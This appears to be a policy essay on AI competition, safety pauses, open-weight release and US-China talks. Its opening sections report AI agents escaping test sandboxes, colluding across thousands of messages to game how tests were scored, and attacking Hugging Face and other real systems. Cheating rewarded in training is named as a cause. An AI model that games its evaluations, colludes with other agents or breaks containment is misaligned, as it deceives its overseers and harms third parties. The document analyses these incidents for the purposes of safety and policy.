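The most serious accident of 2026 happened while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to keep them off the internet. To see the models' full abilities, it left out the safeguards that customers' versions have. Some agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, running their own code on its servers and taking some private data.

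METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, sent two researchers to OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the main aim was to learn how OpenAI would score the test, so that agents with impossible tasks could still pass.

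OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names several causes of the attack. The company's training had reinforced some kinds of cheating. Agents also kept trying when a task seemed impossible, and they adopted goals from one another. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the attack.

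The company also blames missing protection. It found that its set-up for customers could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during this kind of test. Its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026 without the filters that block help with biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Both companies protected their public products better than some other uses of the same technology.

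OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, its staff saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on 27 June led staff to an evaluation in which agents were misusing an internal service, but the people on call advised that stopping the evaluation was unnecessary. The internal service crashed on 4 July. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

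OpenAI does not name time pressure or competition as a cause, although restarting within three days of a crash looks hasty, and a company in less of a hurry might have investigated for longer. METR could not have found such a cause, because it studied the agents' behaviour and not the company's decisions.

### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic found four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems, the earliest in January 2026. All four happened during cybersecurity tests that the same outside partner had built. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. In another, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target.

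At first Anthropic described these mainly as operational failures. In a later assessment, it accepted that it had relied too much on the models' statements that they believed they were in a simulation. It now names two faults in the models besides the configuration error: biased reasoning, in which Claude disregarded evidence that the internet was real, and recklessness in pursuing a narrow task. Anthropic searched Claude's training for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

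Anthropic comes closer than OpenAI to naming time pressure as a cause. Models learn partly by trial and error in training environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing these environments faster than its systems could check them, so flawed ones got through, including some that rewarded cheating. The company thinks these flaws may have contributed to the break-ins.

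It also ran an experiment that makes this more plausible. It trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

This resembles the mechanism that critics of racing describe, because fast development outpaced the checks and may have helped cause an accident. But Anthropic does not say that competition set the pace. It also did not cut its safety work, which was growing, but more slowly than the work it had to check. The three-part test may be too strict here, since letting safety work fall behind can be as dangerous as cutting it.

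The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access. The Indian Express also mentions an OpenAI agent that breached an Australian government health portal.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's detailed accounts involve only closed models, some of which the companies never released, so publishing weights played no direct part in these accidents. Open-weight rivals might have pushed the two companies to move faster, but neither company says so. The tests were also safety work, meant to find out which safeguards the models needed. A developer that never ran them would have avoided these accidents but known less about its models.

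### Applying the test

A stronger case is the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit her. Uber had earlier cut the number of human operators in each car from two to one and disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the operator, who was looking at a phone, and criticised Uber's safety culture. Uber was competing with Waymo, Google's sister company, but the board did not name competition as a cause.

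| Case | Did the developer reduce safety work? | Was competition the reason? | Did an accident result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's test car, 2018 | Yes | Plausible, but not an official finding | Yes |
| GPT-4o tests, 2024 | Reported by staff, denied by OpenAI | Alleged | Alleged, denied by OpenAI |
| OpenAI's long-term safety team, 2024 | Yes | Partly, if Leike is right about products | None linked to it |
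| OpenAI's shorter tests, 2025 | Less time, perhaps not less work | Reported | None linked to them |
| Late or missing safety reports, 2025 | Less disclosure, testing unclear | Not shown | None linked to them |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals, 2025 | Not yet, though it permits cuts | Yes | None linked to it |
| Anthropic's pause pledge, 2026 | Weaker promise, work unclear | Yes | None linked to it |
| Chinese open-weight developers | Little published, no known reduction | Not shown | None linked to it |
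| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | Protection missing, no known reduction | Not named | Yes |
| Anthropic's four incidents, 2026 | Checks fell behind but grew | Not named | Yes |

The effect of competition is clearest in the policies, which have not yet led to accidents. The clearest accidents happened in tests, and nobody has shown that competition contributed to them. Companies have good reason to leave competition out of their own accounts, because admitting that they hurried would help anyone who wanted to sue or regulate them, so their silence on time pressure is weak evidence that there was none.

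### Pauses under competition

OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed down several times in 2026 while competing hard with each other, with Google and with cheaper Chinese models. This counts against the claim that a close race always makes developers cut safety work.

Anthropic's spring pause is the best example of a developer giving up time for safety work. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems, and reinstated those only after fixing them. It also stopped work on most new product features while it improved security. Anthropic did this before it knew that its models had broken into anything. It acted partly because it feared that well-resourced attackers would try to steal its most capable model, but the work still slowed it down in the race.

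Most of the other pauses came after an accident. In the summer Anthropic stopped its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused training on the latest models it meant to release, for two weeks according to Axios, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI says its response brought "significant cost and delays to frontier research". In September an agent got past its internet restrictions during training, and OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India.

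OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed on 28 September. By mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. In his weekly newsletter, *AI #195*, Zvi puts it level with Anthropic's best model on one capability index and three points behind on another. GPT-6.2 Astra later cheated less than any other model in Gray Swan's results, which suggests that OpenAI may have used the delay well.

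A pause after an accident shows that a company responds to problems, but it doesn't show that the company was careful enough beforehand. These pauses also set the companies back less than some safety work might. They lasted weeks, the two companies slowed down at about the same time, and OpenAI stayed among the leading developers. A company might behave differently if it had to stop alone for a year.

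Government action caused some delays. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners because the US government asked it to (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #77*). Export controls took two of Anthropic's models offline in June. Neither episode is strong evidence of how companies behave when left to compete.

### Why incident counts cannot settle the question

A yearly rise in incidents may reflect greater use of agents rather than racing, so incidents should be measured against how often agents had an opportunity to do harm. Suppose a company's agents cause 2 incidents in 100 million runs one year and 6 in a billion runs the next. The count has tripled, but the rate has fallen from 2 to 0.6 per 100 million runs.

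Anthropic has published unusually good figures on how many records it checked for incidents, but the incident rate depends heavily on which records are counted. Its first search covered about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, a single run, among records that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found no other case as severe, which brings the total to seven runs, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is much lower mainly because most of those records come from tasks that gave Claude little reason to attack anything.

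The number of incidents also depends on the unit counted. The Hugging Face attack is one incident, but 700 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched took part in it.

The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look for them. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained that an April incident went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and it came across the fourth incident while gathering records for METR. If OpenAI had not disclosed the attack, the public count for both companies might still be zero.

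METR has documented dozens more cases across all the major AI companies and wants developers to log such behaviour systematically, according to The Decoder. With consistent logs, researchers could check whether incidents per run rise when a company shortens its tests or a rival catches up. This would work for closed models and hosted services, where the company keeps the records. But when people run open weights on their own computers, the developer has no records to search, so the lack of known accidents with open-weight models is weak evidence that they are rare.

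## Can leading developers slow down while others release openly?

A leading developer can pause only for about as long as others need to catch up. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in 2026 lasted weeks, well under the four to seven months by which open-weight models trail the frontier. A much longer slowdown would preserve their lead only if open-weight developers slowed down too. Most leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and neither the Chinese nor the US government has agreed to a slowdown.

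### Withholding and pausing with a four-month lag

Suppose a developer finishes a model and withholds it, and open-weight developers publish an equal one four months later. Anyone who wants that capability waits for whichever comes first:

delay = the shorter of the withholding period and the lag

If the developer withholds its model for three months, everyone waits three months for a model that capable, but if it withholds the model for a year, everyone waits only four months. The wait could be even shorter if a closed rival starts selling an equal model sooner.

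The delay could also be longer. If open-weight developers can match the model only by training on its answers, they can't start until it is on sale, so withholding it for a year would delay everyone by the full year.

Pausing uses up the lead itself. If the leader stops improving its models while followers continue at their usual pace, then

remaining lead = lag − length of the pause

The result again depends on whether followers need the leader's outputs. With a four-month lag:

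| Length of pause | Followers make their own progress | Followers can only copy the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Leader is 2 months ahead | Leader is 2 months ahead |
| 4 months | Level | Level |
| 6 months | Leader is 2 months behind | Level |

Followers who can only copy still catch up when the leader pauses, because its existing models remain on sale, but they can't overtake it. If the leader also cut off access to those models, these followers would stop advancing at once and the lead would stay at four months, but the leader would lose its income. Real followers both copy and do their own research, so they fall somewhere between the two columns.

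A leader can also slow down without stopping. At three quarters of its normal speed, it loses a quarter of a month of its lead each month, so a four-month lead lasts sixteen months. In that time it makes twelve months of normal progress, which leaves four extra months for safety work, the same as a complete stop would. But the leading American companies would have to slow down together, because they are much closer to each other than to their open-weight followers.

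### Who does withholding delay?

So far, everyone waits equally long for a withheld model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, asks what happens if some people can find a substitute sooner than others. The paper compares four policies for a model that is useful for both attack and defence:

- Controlled access, where the developer keeps the weights and decides who may use the model.
- A defender-first window, where selected defenders get the model before the public does.
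- Open weights with default safeguards.
- Open weights with minimal restrictions.

Three groups want the model. Sophisticated attackers, such as states and organised criminals, can steal the weights, distil the model or use a foreign equivalent. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders, who include the many people and organisations that maintain software, often lack the options that sophisticated attackers have.

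Commey assumes that under controlled access each group has a constant chance of finding an adequate substitute. If r is the rate per year, then

chance of still having no substitute after t years = e^(−r × t)

In the paper's main example, r is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait an average of about 13 and 17 months, respectively, for a substitute. After a year, 39 per cent of the attackers and 50 per cent of the defenders would still have none. Releasing the model at the start would therefore have helped a larger share of defenders than of sophisticated attackers. It would also have helped nearly all the opportunistic attackers, who had little chance of finding a substitute on their own.

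To decide which policy is best, Commey adds up the benefits of access and subtracts the harm, counting later years for less. Harm increases with attackers' lead in capabilities over defenders and with opportunistic misuse. Commey also subtracts a one-time penalty for losses that persist because nobody can recall the weights.

Releasing a model works better than withholding it when sophisticated attackers can quickly find substitutes and many independent defenders can use the model. Withholding works better when substitutes are scarce and opportunistic misuse would be severe. If a hostile state already has an equally capable model, withholding this one doesn't weaken that state, so the only remaining reasons to withhold it are to prevent misuse by others and to avoid irreversible losses.

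Default safeguards can be worth having even though experts can remove them, because they still deter casual attackers. But they also hinder some legitimate work.

Open weights with safeguards came out best in 44 per cent of 2,048 combinations of assumptions, the defender-first window in 31 per cent, controlled access in 18 per cent and minimally restricted weights in 7 per cent. Commey chose the numbers behind the assumptions for illustration, so these percentages are not the odds that each policy is right. Controlled access came out best in anywhere from 8 to 32 per cent of combinations, depending on how widely the assumptions could vary.

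Another result matters more for anyone planning a delay. A defender-first window gives a head start only if defenders have their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate d, attackers find substitutes at rate a, and the window lasts t years, then

chance of a head start = d / (d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a) × t))

In Commey's example, defenders take about five months on average (d = 2.5) and attackers about 13 (a = 0.95), so a four-month window works about half the time. If attackers needed only four months on average (a = 3), the same window would work 38 per cent of the time, and even an unlimited one only 45 per cent. A longer window would then help little, so defenders who want better odds would need to install fixes faster.

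The paper assumes that each group searches independently, which does not hold when Chinese developers regularly release open models. When Moonshot published Kimi K3, attackers and defenders got the same substitute for withheld American models on the same day. If that keeps happening, withholding an American model delays everyone by at most the lag before a comparable open release, and the advantage then goes to whoever can use the new model faster. Running it requires hardware as well as the downloaded file. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run K3, which a small hospital won't have, although it could pay for a hosted copy.

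National policy affects how quickly attackers and defenders find a substitute. American chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models, but they cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing one it has already trained. Chinese rules on public AI services apply only within China. American support for open models helps American defenders but also gives foreign attackers substitutes sooner. Commey's policy survey ends in July 2026, before China proposed export licences for its largest models. If officials used those licences to hold back releases, attackers and defenders outside China would both wait longer for substitutes.

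### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reprinted the text and counted 1,224 signatures, just under half of them from Anthropic. By early August there were 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

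In their letter, the employees warned that automated AI research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing frontier AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

China and open-weight models both bear on what the employees asked for, though the employees mentioned neither. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting even though both would gain from cooperating. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, thought an agreement between the United States and China would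 be enough to begin with. OpenAI said it hoped to develop the tools with other laboratories and "the open-source community".

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of very advanced AI, complained that the wording understated the risk. thezvi replied that the vagueness was deliberate and had attracted more signatures. The vagueness also left the hard questions unanswered, including what an open-weight developer would have to stop doing.

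### Amodei's essay

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter. In September he went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models now so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually global coordination. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he does not want to halt training, and he accepts that the size of the American lead limits how far democratic countries can slow down.

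His solution is to lengthen the lead. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* quotes him as expecting restrictions on China to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". If restrictions doubled the lag from four months to eight, American companies could spend up to eight months on safety before Chinese ones caught up. But his third step needs China's agreement, and Beijing has less reason to agree if the United States is trying to hold China back.

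Amodei set out his views on open models in July, after Anthropic declined to sign a letter from other companies supporting them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* quotes him as calling open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and denying that Anthropic had ever sought a ban. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. Anthropic therefore wanted tighter chip controls and action against distillation. It acknowledged that many companies distilling American models also publish their own models' weights, but considered that much less relevant.

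That makes sense if the danger is a more powerful Chinese government, but less sense if it is misuse by criminals, which Amodei also fears. If American companies withhold a model because it is too good at hacking, criminals could still use any open-weight model with the same ability, whichever country it comes from.

### Would a slowdown mainly help the leaders?

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the essay. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

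In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how large it would be, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. He also sees a contradiction in warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that the United States would control it.

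Chinese critics accused Amodei of protecting his business. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Global Times that Anthropic wants to restrict its competitors because cheap Chinese open models threaten it. Some Western readers saw the essay as marketing before Anthropic sells shares to the public. Alberto mentions this reading but takes Amodei's worries at face value.

Anthropic has a financial interest in this. A slowdown alone would hurt the leading developers, because cheaper models would catch up with the ones they sell, but adding restrictions on followers would protect the leaders. Amodei wants both the slowdown and the restrictions. Commey points out that a company earns money from controlling access whether or not the control makes anyone safer, so it may withhold more than is good for society. A company that gains customers by releasing openly may instead release too much, because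 the harm from misuse falls on others.

It is better to judge such proposals by whom they constrain than by guessing at motives. Evaluators inside Anthropic would constrain Anthropic, while chip controls constrain only its Chinese rivals. Amodei turned to legislation in November. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". An American law could require Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back a model, but not Moonshot.

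### The US-China dialogue

At their summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the talks would take place by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested they could cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called the talks an "important pathway" but wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

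On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that Bessent said the two countries also expected to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that officials had not said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. It is unclear whether the November session took place.

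Trump and Xi met that month in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Trump told Fox News that both leaders want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The same week, the United States tightened limits on Chinese companies' remote access to its chips. Neither government has promised to slow development or restrict open releases as part of the talks.

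For the incident channel to work, China would need to require its companies to report serious incidents and be willing to pass the reports on. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that the United States needs such a system too, and that both sides must agree on which incidents are serious enough to report. Open-weight developers could share their test results, but they would have no records of most incidents.

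If a Chinese company publishes a model's weights and claims that the model passed a safety test, American officials can download it and repeat the test. They can't tell from a published model whether a company has paused, so checking that would probably require monitoring large data centres. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of verifying them. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts that the two countries can agree on much more than they did in September.

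### Staged release after independent testing

In a staged release, a developer lets a few people use a model first and widens access as evidence about its risks comes in. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after opening its hosted service. Commey uses these cases to show how much release schedules vary. A delay improves safety only if someone uses the time to test the model or prepare defences.

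In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that helps defenders by checking software flaws found with AI and passing them to the people who can fix them. The announcement gave no figures on how quickly the flaws are fixed, and whether a defender-first window works depends on that speed.

Staged release works only if China holds back comparable models for as long as the United States does. If Chinese models are four months behind and are released openly, an American developer that plans a six-month window gets only four months before a comparable model is public. China's proposed licensing system could help, because officials could ask for test results when a company files to publish a large model, but they currently promise to grant those licences automatically.

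Open-weight developers would have to let outsiders test their models before publication and wait for the results. The testers should also try to remove the safeguards and retrain the model for harmful tasks, as attackers will. OpenAI ran such tests on its gpt-oss models before releasing them in 2025.

Compliance would be fairly easy to check for models that developers publish. A tester can record a digital fingerprint of the file it examined, and anyone can check whether the published file matches. It is harder to know whether the testers were independent and thorough, or whether someone with early access leaked the weights.

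### Public money for safer open models

Hedlin wants the United States to compete with Chinese open-weight models by making safer ones. The government would promise to pay developers once they deliver open models that meet set performance and safety standards. Hedlin thinks this would cost tens of billions of dollars. Federal agencies would also favour secure American open models when they need something they can customise and run themselves. Closed developers could sell open-weight developers the right to train on the closed models' outputs, which would make some distillation legal.

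This plan needs nothing from China at the start. Hedlin argues that it would make a later agreement with China easier, because both countries would have leading open models to regulate. If only China had them, an American proposal for common rules would look like an attempt to hold China back. The United States could also share methods for removing dangerous abilities from models, as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union and later Russia.

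American open-weight developers would have to build safeguards that users cannot easily remove, which nobody can yet do reliably. The government could check the safeguards by paying testers to attack each model before it pays the developer. Safer American models would reduce accidents among people who switch to them, but criminals could keep using less safe Chinese ones. More capable American open models would help followers catch up, leaving the leaders less time to slow down.

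### Antitrust protection for scheduled releases

Companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell. One OpenAI employee who signed the July letter cited antitrust as an obstacle to a coordinated slowdown. AI companies have asked Congress for a safe harbour, a legal exemption that would let them cooperate against security threats such as distillation.

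The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving them the exemption in exchange for publishing capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each version has passed an independent risk evaluation. The think tank says developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are too irregular to plan around.

The released models would have to be good enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and of little use to anyone copying the companies' best work. The Manhattan Institute admits that this leaves a narrow range. With a four-month lag, an American company that published each model one month after launch would give it to Chinese developers three months before they could have matched it themselves. If the company waited eight months, Chinese open models would have been better for four months, and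 few people would want the American one. Publishing after three or four months would give away little and might still attract users, but the schedule would have to change whenever the lag did.

The exchange does not require China's cooperation, and existing open-weight developers would not have to change anything unless they wanted the exemption. The new duties would fall mainly on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Release dates are public, so a missed deadline would be obvious and Congress could make the exemption lapse. A company could still meet the schedule by releasing a deliberately weak model, so the rules would need to set a minimum level of capability. They would also need to allow delays when a model fails its risk evaluation, or the schedule would give companies a reason to rush. The exemption would help companies slow down only if Congress wrote it to cover agreements about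 pace as well as cooperation on security.
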